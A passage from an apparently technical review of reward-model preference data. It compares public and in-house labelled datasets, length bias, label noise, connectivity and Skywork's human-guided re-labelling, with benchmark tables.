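| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, all English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
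| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The number of pairs explains very little of the difference in scores here. Skywork's collection is about eight times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference but scored 3.7 points lower on both benchmarks. The 4,918 science pairs did as well as the full HelpSteer3 dataset. INF-ORM-Preference, another mixture of existing data, scored 76.3% and 66.9%.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. A JudgeBench score of 70% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. For each dataset, NVIDIA also tried three learning rates and several stopping points and reported one result, without saying whether it used the benchmark scores to choose that result. But the 8.8-point gap on RM-Bench between the multilingual data and Skywork's is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

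### Length bias

The multilingual data did best on RM-Bench, which is odd because the benchmark is in English and the multilingual pairs are in 13 other languages. The reason seems to be that answer length affected the multilingual reward model less. When the right and wrong answers were both concise, the English and multilingual models were almost equally accurate, at 84.6% and 84.7%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the wrong answer with a longer version that was still wrong, the English model's accuracy fell by 24.8 points to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell by only 6.4 points to 78.3%. Adding headings and bullet points to the long wrong answer lowered accuracy by a further 4.9 points for the English model and 1.6 points for the multilingual model.

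So the two models were about equally good at spotting an error, but the English model was much more likely to overlook one in a long answer. It probably learned this from the annotators, who preferred longer answers in every part of HelpSteer3, but to different degrees. The table shows this preference alongside the scores of reward models each trained on a single part. In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones, the wrong answer does.

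| Training data | Extra length of chosen answers | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
| Science | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |

The subset with the weakest preference for length produced the reward model least affected by style, and the subset with the strongest preference produced the one most affected. The comparison has only four data points, and the multilingual subset also came from a different vendor and had older prompts and shorter answers. Formatting fits this pattern less well. Chosen answers in the multilingual subset had 3.6 times as many headings as rejected ones, the largest contrast in the dataset, yet formatting affected the multilingual model less. But headings were rare in all the data, so the model may have had few chances to learn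 from them.

NVIDIA told annotators that length should normally have no direct effect on the ranking, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. The labels still favored longer answers. Some of this preference may be legitimate, since a longer answer often contains more useful information. But control over the guidelines is one of the main attractions of in-house annotation, and here it didn't prevent a length preference.

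A length bias hurts a reward model more on some evaluations than on others. The English model had the best JudgeBench score of all the conventional reward models, and favoring longer responses can help a model predict Chatbot Arena votes.

### Code data and code tests

The reward model trained only on code comparisons did poorly on code. It scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code section, below the 68.5% scored by the model trained on science comparisons. On JudgeBench's coding questions, it scored 54.8%, where guessing would get 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators' criteria differed from the benchmarks'. NVIDIA had asked its annotators to consider whether the code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. The benchmarks measure only correctness, and the solutions in RM-Bench often have few comments.

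The result is less bad than it first looks. On RM-Bench's code section, the code-only model beat the general-only model (63.1%) and the models trained on the three outside datasets (60.6% to 63.7%). JudgeBench has only 42 coding questions, of which the code-only model got 23 right and the science-only model 28. A team that wants readable, well-commented code might reasonably prefer the code-only model. It also had the second-highest overall JudgeBench score (72.0%), behind the English model, mainly because it did well on the general knowledge questions, which is hard to explain.

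### When more data made things worse

Adding the multilingual pairs to the English ones lowered the score from 79.9% to 78.5% on RM-Bench and from 73.7% to 68.9% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to style having different effects in the two parts of the data. If one set of scores has to fit both parts, the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues implies that training will produce a compromise weighted by how often each kind of pair appears. English pairs outnumber multilingual pairs four to one. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the combined model scored 71.9%, close to the English model's 71.1% and well below the multilingual model's 80.0%.

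Another possible explanation is that a reward model, because it takes the prompt as input, could learn to favour length in English and not in other languages. An English benchmark would then show only the preference in English. Neither explanation accounts for the JudgeBench score, which was slightly lower than that of both separate models. It was 17 questions below the English model's score, and some of that difference may be chance.

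NVIDIA also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The combined data gave the best JudgeBench result, 75.1%, but the multilingual data alone still did better on RM-Bench, by 84.2% to 82.7%. These models started from a version of Llama with extra training in reasoning. When NVIDIA used the same method and data with the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the scores fell to 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench. These drops, of about 10 and 22 points, are larger than the difference between any two datasets in the first table.

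### Combining Tulu and Skywork data

Combining datasets worked better in the experiments for RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, most of them on Skywork's 80,000 pairs, on the 270,000 pairs of the Tulu mixture, or on both. They used three stages of a Tulu language model as starting points. The table gives the average RewardBench 2 score of the best run for each combination.

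| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised training only | 63.5% | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference tuning | 62.0% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7% | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4% | 70.5% | 72.8% |

Skywork's data produced higher overall scores than Tulu's every time, despite being less than a third of the size, and combining the two always produced the highest overall scores. The combination kept most of Skywork's advantage on Focus and Safety and most of Tulu's on Factuality, though it often wasn't the best in individual domains. With the first starting model, it scored 88.9% on Focus, against 93.7% for Skywork's data alone, and 73.3% on Factuality, against 74.3% for Tulu's alone. On Math, it scored 57.9%, lower than either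 dataset alone.

About 7 points of Qwen's 8.8-point gain over Skywork's data alone came from Ties and precise instruction following, the two domains with the fewest prompts, so the gain should be interpreted with some caution.

Combining data may have helped here and not at NVIDIA because Tulu and Skywork seem to be strong in different domains, and RewardBench 2 averages over domains. The English and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3, by contrast, push the reward model toward different length preferences, which RM-Bench tests in every domain. The combined Tulu and Skywork set was also the largest. Malik and colleagues found that training on only a sample of each dataset lowered the scores, so some of the gain may have come from the amount of data rather than its variety. They also picked the best run for each combination by its benchmark score, which makes all the figures somewhat too high.

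The starting model again mattered about as much as the data. Meta made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with in-house data, while the Tulu team made Tulu 3 8B from the same base model with an open recipe. With the combined preference data, reward models that started from Meta's version scored 4.1 to 4.6 points higher than those that started from Tulu 3. Meta's private data may therefore improve even a reward model trained only on public preference pairs, through the starting model. This evidence is indirect, since the two starting models differ in much more than their preference data.

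### An earlier study of size and noise

Some of these results had precedents in 2024, when *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compared four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The starting models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

More data usually improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though larger models gained less. HH-RLHF was especially repetitive, and between 10% and 25% of it was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. The choice of dataset mattered more than the amount of data. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF could give better results than training on 140,000 from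 HH-RLHF.

The label-swapping experiment mentioned earlier was part of this study. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of the labels are then swapped. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A is still the majority choice, so a reward model with enough data would score it higher, but the gap between the two scores should shrink from 1.39 to 0.49. In the experiment, the predicted preferences likewise moved towards 50% as the noise increased. When data are limited, a smaller gap makes it easier to rank the two responses in the wrong order, which is why noise does eventually reduce accuracy.

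With 30% of labels swapped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate their robustness, because a model that fell from 70% accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing would still keep 71% of its accuracy. The UltraFeedback labels clearly could tolerate a lot of random error, since every model trained on them kept at least 93%. Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF kept the least, 78.9%, and if its best accuracy was around 70%, the noise removed three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

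The study's last experiment used pairs whose two answers differed a lot in content. Training on these pairs instead of a random sample often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Training a reward model on one preference dataset and measuring its accuracy on another tests transfer more directly than a benchmark does, since benchmark pairs were not collected for training. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. The table shows their helpfulness results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on each dataset's own labels.

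| Training data | Test: Anthropic Helpful | Test: HelpSteer3 | Test: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

On each test set, the reward model trained on data from the same source scored highest. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3's test set and 61.0% on Anthropic's, a drop of 18.4 points before rounding. Of that drop, 6.7 points arise because Anthropic's labels are harder to predict, since even a model trained on them reached only 72.6%. The other 11.7 points come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's data.

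By this second measure, the Llama models and a matching set based on Qwen3 8B lost an average of 8.4 points when trained on the wrong helpfulness dataset. Le and colleagues report an average loss of 5.2 points when they include the harmlessness datasets, which implies a loss of only about 2 points for those datasets alone.

The harmlessness datasets also resemble one another more. Their chosen answers average between 38 and 82 tokens, and in all three the shorter answer usually wins. Chosen answers average 56 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3. The largest losses were between Anthropic's data and HelpSteer3, whose chosen answers differ most in length. Many other things vary along with length, so this only suggests that length differences caused the losses.

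Whether people or a language model supplied the labels seems to have mattered less. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled Anthropic's data and HelpSteer3. The UltraFeedback model predicted the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers better than the HelpSteer3 model did, and those of HelpSteer3's annotators better than the Anthropic model did. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. UltraFeedback's answers also fall between those of the other two datasets in length, which may explain the result.

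### Weak labels and lost features

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on those labels. This imitates a future in which people judge the work of models more capable than themselves.

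The weak labels did surprisingly little damage. On average, they lowered the large model's score by about 1 point on the dataset it trained on. On other datasets, the model lost 5.2 points from the change of dataset alone and a further 1.2 from the weak labels. Better labels on the same pairs would have recovered only the 1.2 points.

The researchers attribute poor transfer to how training changes the starting model, which already has internal features that are useful for judging many kinds of answer. Training on one dataset strengthens whichever features predict its labels. If detailed formatting happens to go with good answers in that dataset, the model can come to rely on formatting while more general features weaken. This shortcut still works on held-out pairs from the same source, but it may fail on another dataset.

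To test this, they added a penalty to the loss that grows as the model's internal activations move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model:

loss = preference loss + λ · (distance from the starting model's activations)

Le and colleagues called the method ANCHOR. For the Llama model with weak HelpSteer3 labels, it raised accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness test from 54.4% to 61.2%, and on HelpSteer3 itself from 75.7% to 77.6%. Stopping training early also improved transfer, but by less. For the Qwen model in the same setting, however, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic's test from 59.4% to 56.8%. Shifting features are at most part of the explanation. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, answers and labelling policy all at once.

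Another method, SEAM, had the large model write general principles for judging each pair before the small model chose a label. Trained this way on HelpSteer3's pairs, the Qwen model reached 67.6% accuracy on Anthropic's test, compared with 58.4% when it learned from HelpSteer3's own labels. But its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Some of what a reward model learns from a dataset's labels apparently applies only to that dataset.

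### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues ask which comparisons a training set needs to contain for a reward model to transfer. Suppose the set compares answers A with B and C with D, all to the same prompt, but never compares A or B with C or D. Adding 100 to the scores of both C and D would not change the difference between the scores in any training pair, so the loss would stay the same. If the test compares A with C, the training data provide no basis for choosing between them, however many labels there are.

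The researchers measure this problem with a quantity they call connectivity:

λ = the minimum, over f and g, of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

This λ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula. Here f and g are any two ways of scoring answers that the model could learn, and Δf is the difference between the scores f gives to the two answers in a training pair. The numerator is how much f and g disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they disagree about the answers in the test. If they nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test, λ is close to zero and we can't tell from the training data which is right.

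In the example, if the test draws the four answers equally often and the model can give them any scores, λ is 0. Adding a comparison between B and C, used as often as the other two, raises λ to 0.78. Comparing all six pairs equally often raises it to 2.67.

A real reward model learns how much weight to give to features that many answers share, rather than a separate score for every answer. Connectivity is therefore low when the training pairs hardly differ in a feature that varies a lot in the test data. For example, a dataset of two-sentence answers contains little information about how much headings should count.

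Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true score gap is at least k) − C / (k²λ)

for any positive k. C depends on the complexity of the model and falls as the number of training pairs grows. For many kinds of model it falls roughly with the square root of that number, so doubling the connectivity improves the guarantee about as much as collecting four times as many pairs. The true score gaps matter too, because a small error in the scores is enough to reverse a close pair.

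This is a worst-case guarantee, and a reward model can do much better. In simulations with 16 artificial items, low connectivity reliably coincided with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. Choosing the comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the true gaps were large.

For a test on real data, the researchers took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. For each dataset, they kept Llama 3.1 8B Instruct frozen and trained only a final layer to turn its features into a score. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

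| Training data | Average gap between scores | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on SHP's Reddit votes scored within 4 points of those trained on UltraFeedback's own training data, and higher than those trained on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, which both compare chatbot answers. This is surprisingly good, given that people wrote SHP's answers and strangers voted on them. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the result to coverage. SHP and UltraFeedback cover many ordinary subjects, while much of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety.

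Connectivity does not fully predict how the datasets rank in accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which the researchers attribute to its smaller score gaps. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but at least equal accuracy. Two factors can easily fit four datasets, so these results are a weak test of the theory. The test labels came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on 26 million private pairs, so the accuracies measure agreement with another reward model, not with people.

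### What in-house data might change

These experiments use only public preference datasets, so they don't directly measure the value of in-house labels, but they do help interpret Meta's 2023 results. On Meta's helpfulness test, its own reward model beat Open Assistant's by 9.4 points. Le and colleagues' models lost 8.4 points on average, and as many as 13.9, just because they were trained on a different public helpfulness dataset from the one used in the test. We would therefore expect a lead of about the size of Meta's from training and testing on data from the same source, even if Meta's annotators were no better than anyone else's. Meta's larger starting models would also have added to its lead.

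The home advantage is still useful if the test resembles the work the reward model will do. A company that collects comparisons of its own model's answers to its own customers' requests should get high connectivity to that work almost automatically. Connectivity depends on which answers are compared, not on which answer won, so the company could also calculate it before paying for labels and check whether a public dataset already covers its customers' requests. But good coverage doesn't guarantee that the labels follow the company's standards. Training on NVIDIA's code comparisons still gave poor results on tests that counted only whether the code worked.

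A company could find out what its annotators add by having them re-label the pairs in a public dataset, then training two reward models from the same starting model, one on the original labels and one on the new. The prompts, the answers and the number of pairs would stay the same. None of these studies compared in-house and public labels in this way.

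## Filtering and re-labelling public data

Several teams have tried parts of that experiment by keeping the prompts and answers of public datasets and removing, replacing or swapping the labels. If better labels alone greatly improve a reward model, then some of the apparent advantage of in-house data comes from label quality, which others can fix.

### Finding doubtful labels by vote

One way to find doubtful labels is to train several reward models on the data and check which pairs they still rank the other way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University did this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, using ten reward models, each trained on HH-RLHF in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning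 that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label.

The gap also indicated how reliable the original label was. It was 0.003 for a pair in which both answers to a request for a running routine were clarifying questions, and 9.2 for one in which the annotator preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps.

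The researchers then sorted the training data by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. The tenth with the largest gaps did not produce the best model, apparently because a model could fit that data by learning superficial patterns.

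A pair can have a negative gap without anyone having made a mistake, because its only label may record a minority's choice. If any two annotators agreed on 63% of comparisons, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would contradict at least 24% of the labels. Ordinary disagreement could therefore explain the entire quarter of pairs that the vote flagged.

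Swapping such labels can still help training, because it replaces a minority's choice with the majority's. But it changes what the reward model predicts. The ordinary reward model did better on the original validation set than the ones trained on corrected labels, so the correction made the models worse at predicting what those crowdworkers would choose. Wang and colleagues say the ordinary model had overfitted to noise, and they put more trust in validation labels from GPT-4, on which the corrected models were more stable.

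More votes on each pair would separate mistakes from close calls, but they are expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating the share of people who prefer an answer, within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels if opinion is evenly divided and 35 if it is divided 90 to 10. Instead of collecting more votes, they trained one reward model on HH-RLHF and discarded the pairs whose two answers it scored most similarly, whichever answer scored higher.

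To check that small gaps meant close calls, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half and matched the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it did so on fewer than 40% and matched the labels less than half the time. They also report that filtering raised their reward models' "calibrated accuracy", but this is weaker evidence because they calculate it from a model's own score gaps, which training on clear pairs would probably widen anyway.

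### Skywork's selection of 80,000 pairs

Skywork AI's first dataset, from 2024, consists of pairs selected from public datasets, with their original labels. Liu and colleagues began with about 378,000 pairs from seven datasets. About 93% came from the machine-written Magpie collections, which the reward model ArmoRM had labelled. The team ranked these pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two answers, then kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model higher than answers from 70-billion-parameter models. The team suspected a bias, so it subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores before ranking.

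For safety, they used pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Training on all the adversarial ones reduced the reward model's general accuracy by more than it improved safety, so they kept only those that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly. In the final set of 81,973 pairs, ArmoRM supplied 73% of the labels, people 17% and GPT-4 10%.

The 2024 paper compares this selection with the full 378,000 pairs and with another team's public mixture of about 700,000, using the same two starting models. The table gives RewardBench scores.

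| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Other team's mixture, 700,000 pairs | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Skywork's seven datasets, 378,000 pairs | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Skywork's selection, 80,000 pairs | 92.5% | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing different datasets. Cutting 378,000 pairs to 80,000 added only 0.7 and 1.2 points, though it also greatly reduced the compute needed for training. Nearly 90% of the lead over the 700,000-pair mixture came from RewardBench's Chat Hard section. The polished but faulty answers in that section resemble those in OffsetBias, one of Skywork's seven datasets.

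The advantage was much smaller on a wider range of tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that a reward model they trained on the 700,000-pair mixture averaged 68.7% over seven benchmarks. Their 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, trained on the selection without the overlapping test prompts, averaged 69.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the two training recipes differed somewhat, but it suggests that the selection mainly suited RewardBench. In 2024, further filtering with several language models raised the larger model's RewardBench score to 96.3%, and adding 20,000 pairs from the discarded Magpie data raised it to 96.8%. The team held these versions back for more testing and said it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting.

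### A closed dataset thirty times the size

The InternLM2 reward models, released earlier in 2024, offer a rare comparison with private data. They were trained on 2.4 million unreleased preference pairs in English and Chinese, labelled by both people and AI. The 20-billion-parameter version averages 67.1% on the same seven benchmarks, 2 points below Skywork's model, which has less than half as many parameters and was trained on about a thirtieth as many pairs.

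This doesn't show that the public pairs were better, because the reward models started from different language models. Skywork used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model that Meta had already trained on in-house preference data. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, changing only the starting model could shift scores by more than 4 points. The benchmarks are also largely in English, so they measure little of what InternLM2's reward model learned from its Chinese pairs.

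Skywork's lead over InternLM2 also depends on a single benchmark, RewardBench 2, where Skywork's model scores 71.8% and InternLM2's scores 56.3%. Without that benchmark, Skywork averages 68.7% and InternLM2 averages 68.9%. Small changes in Skywork's data mattered about as much, since the version trained before the team removed the overlapping prompts averaged 70.1%. Still, the comparison shows that millions of private pairs don't guarantee a better reward model.

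### How Skywork re-labelled 40 million pairs

For its second generation of reward models, Skywork gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. At least 97% of the pairs had never been labelled by a human. Language models or automatic rules had picked the preferred answers, so the project mostly involved repairing AI-labelled data.

Language models first recorded each pair's task type, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was and which qualities a good answer needed, and wrote a short guideline for judging that pair. When people checked 500 of these descriptions, they agreed with the task type 96% of the time and with the judgement of objectivity 87%.

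Human annotators then labelled a small part of the collection, beginning with pairs from the 2024 selection. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. They had to search the web to check factual claims, and they used a language model to run code. Liu and colleagues call these labels "gold" and those produced by language models "silver".

The next steps formed a loop, which the team ran eight times. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, they then searched the unchecked collection for similar pairs, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer, the number of similar pairs is

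k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A gold pair that the model got wrong brings in eight similar pairs. A pair it got right brings in four if the model's probability was 0.6, and one if it was 0.95.

Several language models then labelled the new pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs with human gold labels as examples. Each model judged a pair several times, and the team combined the verdicts first within each model and then across models. People then added more gold labels and the loop repeated, covering about a million pairs in total.

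The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. The team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and kept a pair if this model agreed with the original label and either the best reward model from the loop or the language models also agreed. This left about 26 million pairs. For an experimental version of the largest reward model, the team also used pairs from the other 14 million, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

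To test the filter, people judged samples of the pairs it kept and the pairs it reversed. They agreed with the label on 86% of the kept pairs and with the swapped label on 92% of the reversed pairs. When the team filtered with its 2024 reward models instead, agreement fell to about 70% and 60%. If the 86% and 92% rates held for all 40 million pairs, Skywork's annotators would have rejected about 41% of the original labels. Some of those rejections may come from differences between Skywork's guidelines and those of the original datasets.

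### What the human labels added

Skywork measured the effect of curation using an early, 16-million-pair version of the collection. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the same accumulated pairs, with the labels treated differently for each model.

| Treatment of labels | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
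| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels swapped | 73.0% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

Adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the seed data. Earlier experiments found that reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise, so this many pairs should have helped if the labelling errors had been random. The errors in the public labels are therefore probably systematic, such as a preference for one model's style, and more data with the same bias only reinforces it.

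In a closer test of one round of the loop, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved on the seed model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved on it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points to their unaided result.

Skywork also tested what made the human labels useful. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs under different conditions, with a similar mix of tasks in each set. The reward model trained on the seed data scored 71.0%.

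| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Also the language models' description of the pair | 72.1% | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2% | 3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is smaller than that, so it may be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain the gain of 3.2. This is the closest any of these studies comes to re-labelling public pairs in-house. It suggests that a company may gain little over the existing labels by asking annotators which of two answers is better, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF, and may gain much more by paying them to look up facts and run code.

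How far this applies depends on the task. Skywork estimates that about three quarters of the pairs have an objectively better answer, and several of the benchmarks test correctness. For subjective tasks, such as choosing the better of two poems, there is no correct answer to look up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, which tells annotators what qualities to look for in each pair, may miss minority preferences.

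The results also don't separate human judgement from that of the chatbots the annotators consulted. On objective pairs, people without such tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, while language models given gold examples matched them 93% of the time. This comparison is biased towards the language models, because chatbots had helped to make the gold labels and the examples came from the same gold set. Still, much of what Skywork calls human curation is people checking answers with the help of strong AI.

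The finding that language models can't curate the data alone may already be out of date. Skywork later combined all the language models from the project, including newer ones that could search the web, and had them judge the seven benchmarks directly. Together they averaged 86.0%, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. Judges that accurate could probably remove many more bad labels without human examples than the judges in the early tests did. The team couldn't afford to try fully automatic curation with the newest models of 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

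### Public text and private judgements

The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averages 85.8% on the seven benchmarks, 16.7 points more than Skywork's 2024 model of the same size. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so most of the gain must come from the data. The number of preference pairs also grew more than 300-fold, but the experiments with original labels suggest that adding pairs alone would have helped little.

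Accuracy also rose on a test of human preference, the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, from 62.2% to 77.3%. A reward model that Skywork trained only on a public set of 100,000 Arena votes reached 69.4%. Training on the re-labelled data apparently helped a model predict visitors' choices better than training on a large sample of their own votes did, although the 40 million pairs probably included such votes too. The experimental version with the swapped labels scored higher still, at 79.8%, but its knowledge score on JudgeBench fell sharply when Zhilin Wang removed an irrelevant instruction from the questions.

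The human labels were cheap by industry standards. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. At Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, they cost about $8,000 to $80,000. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at $500,000. Skywork's estimate leaves out the authors' own unpaid labelling, language model fees and the cost of training.

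Skywork-Reward-V2 uses public prompts and answers, but its quality depends on in-house annotation of well under 1% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore benefit from private judgements without needing millions of them, if they are used to correct a much larger public collection.

Skywork published the weights of its eight reward models but, unlike in 2024, not the training pairs, so other developers can use the models but can't easily examine the data behind them. The 2025 paper says the collection includes only sources whose licences permit redistribution, and describes the licence and attribution files that would accompany the data. Releasing the pairs could still raise the same legal problem as UltraFeedback, because many of the labels came from GPT-4o and other commercial models.

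Outsiders can use the weights to confirm the benchmark scores. Confirming that human guidance caused the gains is much harder because it requires Skywork's gold labels or a new set made in the same way. All the ablations described here are Skywork's own, and the company ran the most detailed ones for only one round because repeating the whole loop would have taken too long. Another team could try the method on a smaller scale. Skywork reports that its first 290,000 or so curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, a 70-billion-parameter one, and suggests this could be done for $50,000.

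### POLAR's 150,000 rankings

A second hybrid, called POLAR, uses in-house labels differently. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University first trained a reward model without any preference labels, using text from 184 language models and intermediate versions of them. The reward model saw two continuations of a passage by the same language model and one by a different model, and learned to give the matching pair a higher score. This stage taught it to recognise how similar two answers are.

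Company staff then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. Most prompts came from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which also supplied two of the answers. A strong language model such as GPT-4o wrote the third. In this second phase, the reward model learned to treat the second-best answer as closer to the best one than the worst answer is. Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR therefore needs a good reference answer to compare with each new answer it scores.

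The human rankings were a small but important part of the training. The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model picked the preferred answer 66.3% of the time before training on them and 74.0% afterwards, compared with 72.4% for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024. POLAR had the advantage of seeing the top-ranked answer as its reference. Dou and colleagues also gave the older models references, but those models had not been trained to use them and usually did worse with them.

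To measure how much each component contributed, the team trained the same policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, with different 7-billion-parameter reward models and tested each resulting model on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model used to train the policy | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| Staff rankings, conventional training | 59.7% |
| Staff rankings and reference answers | 60.8% |
| Staff rankings, reference answers and POLAR's first phase | 63.2% |

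The staff rankings alone account for 3.2 of the 6.7 points gained. A policy trained with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, which used public labels, scored 57.9%. The score was 1.8 points higher with a conventional reward model of similar size trained on the staff's labels, but the starting models, prompts and answers also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. For the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, the staff rankings alone added only 1.1 points, while POLAR's first phase added 3.1.

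The POLAR paper presents its method as needing far fewer labels than its rivals, and its comparison lists 40 million labelled pairs for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. That figure is for Skywork's second generation, but the paper tested first-generation models, which had trained on about 80,000 pairs. POLAR used more labelled examples than those models did, and the project's staff ranked every example by hand. POLAR's way of saving labels also requires a lot of computing, since the first phase of training the larger model occupied 912 graphics processors for about a week.

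## Whether a reward model trained on some annotators fits others

Skywork's team corrected millions of public preference pairs to match the judgement of fewer than 20 annotators. A chatbot's users may want different things from those annotators. If one group's labels predict another group's choices well, a company has less reason to hire its own annotators.

### OpenAI's test on left-out labellers

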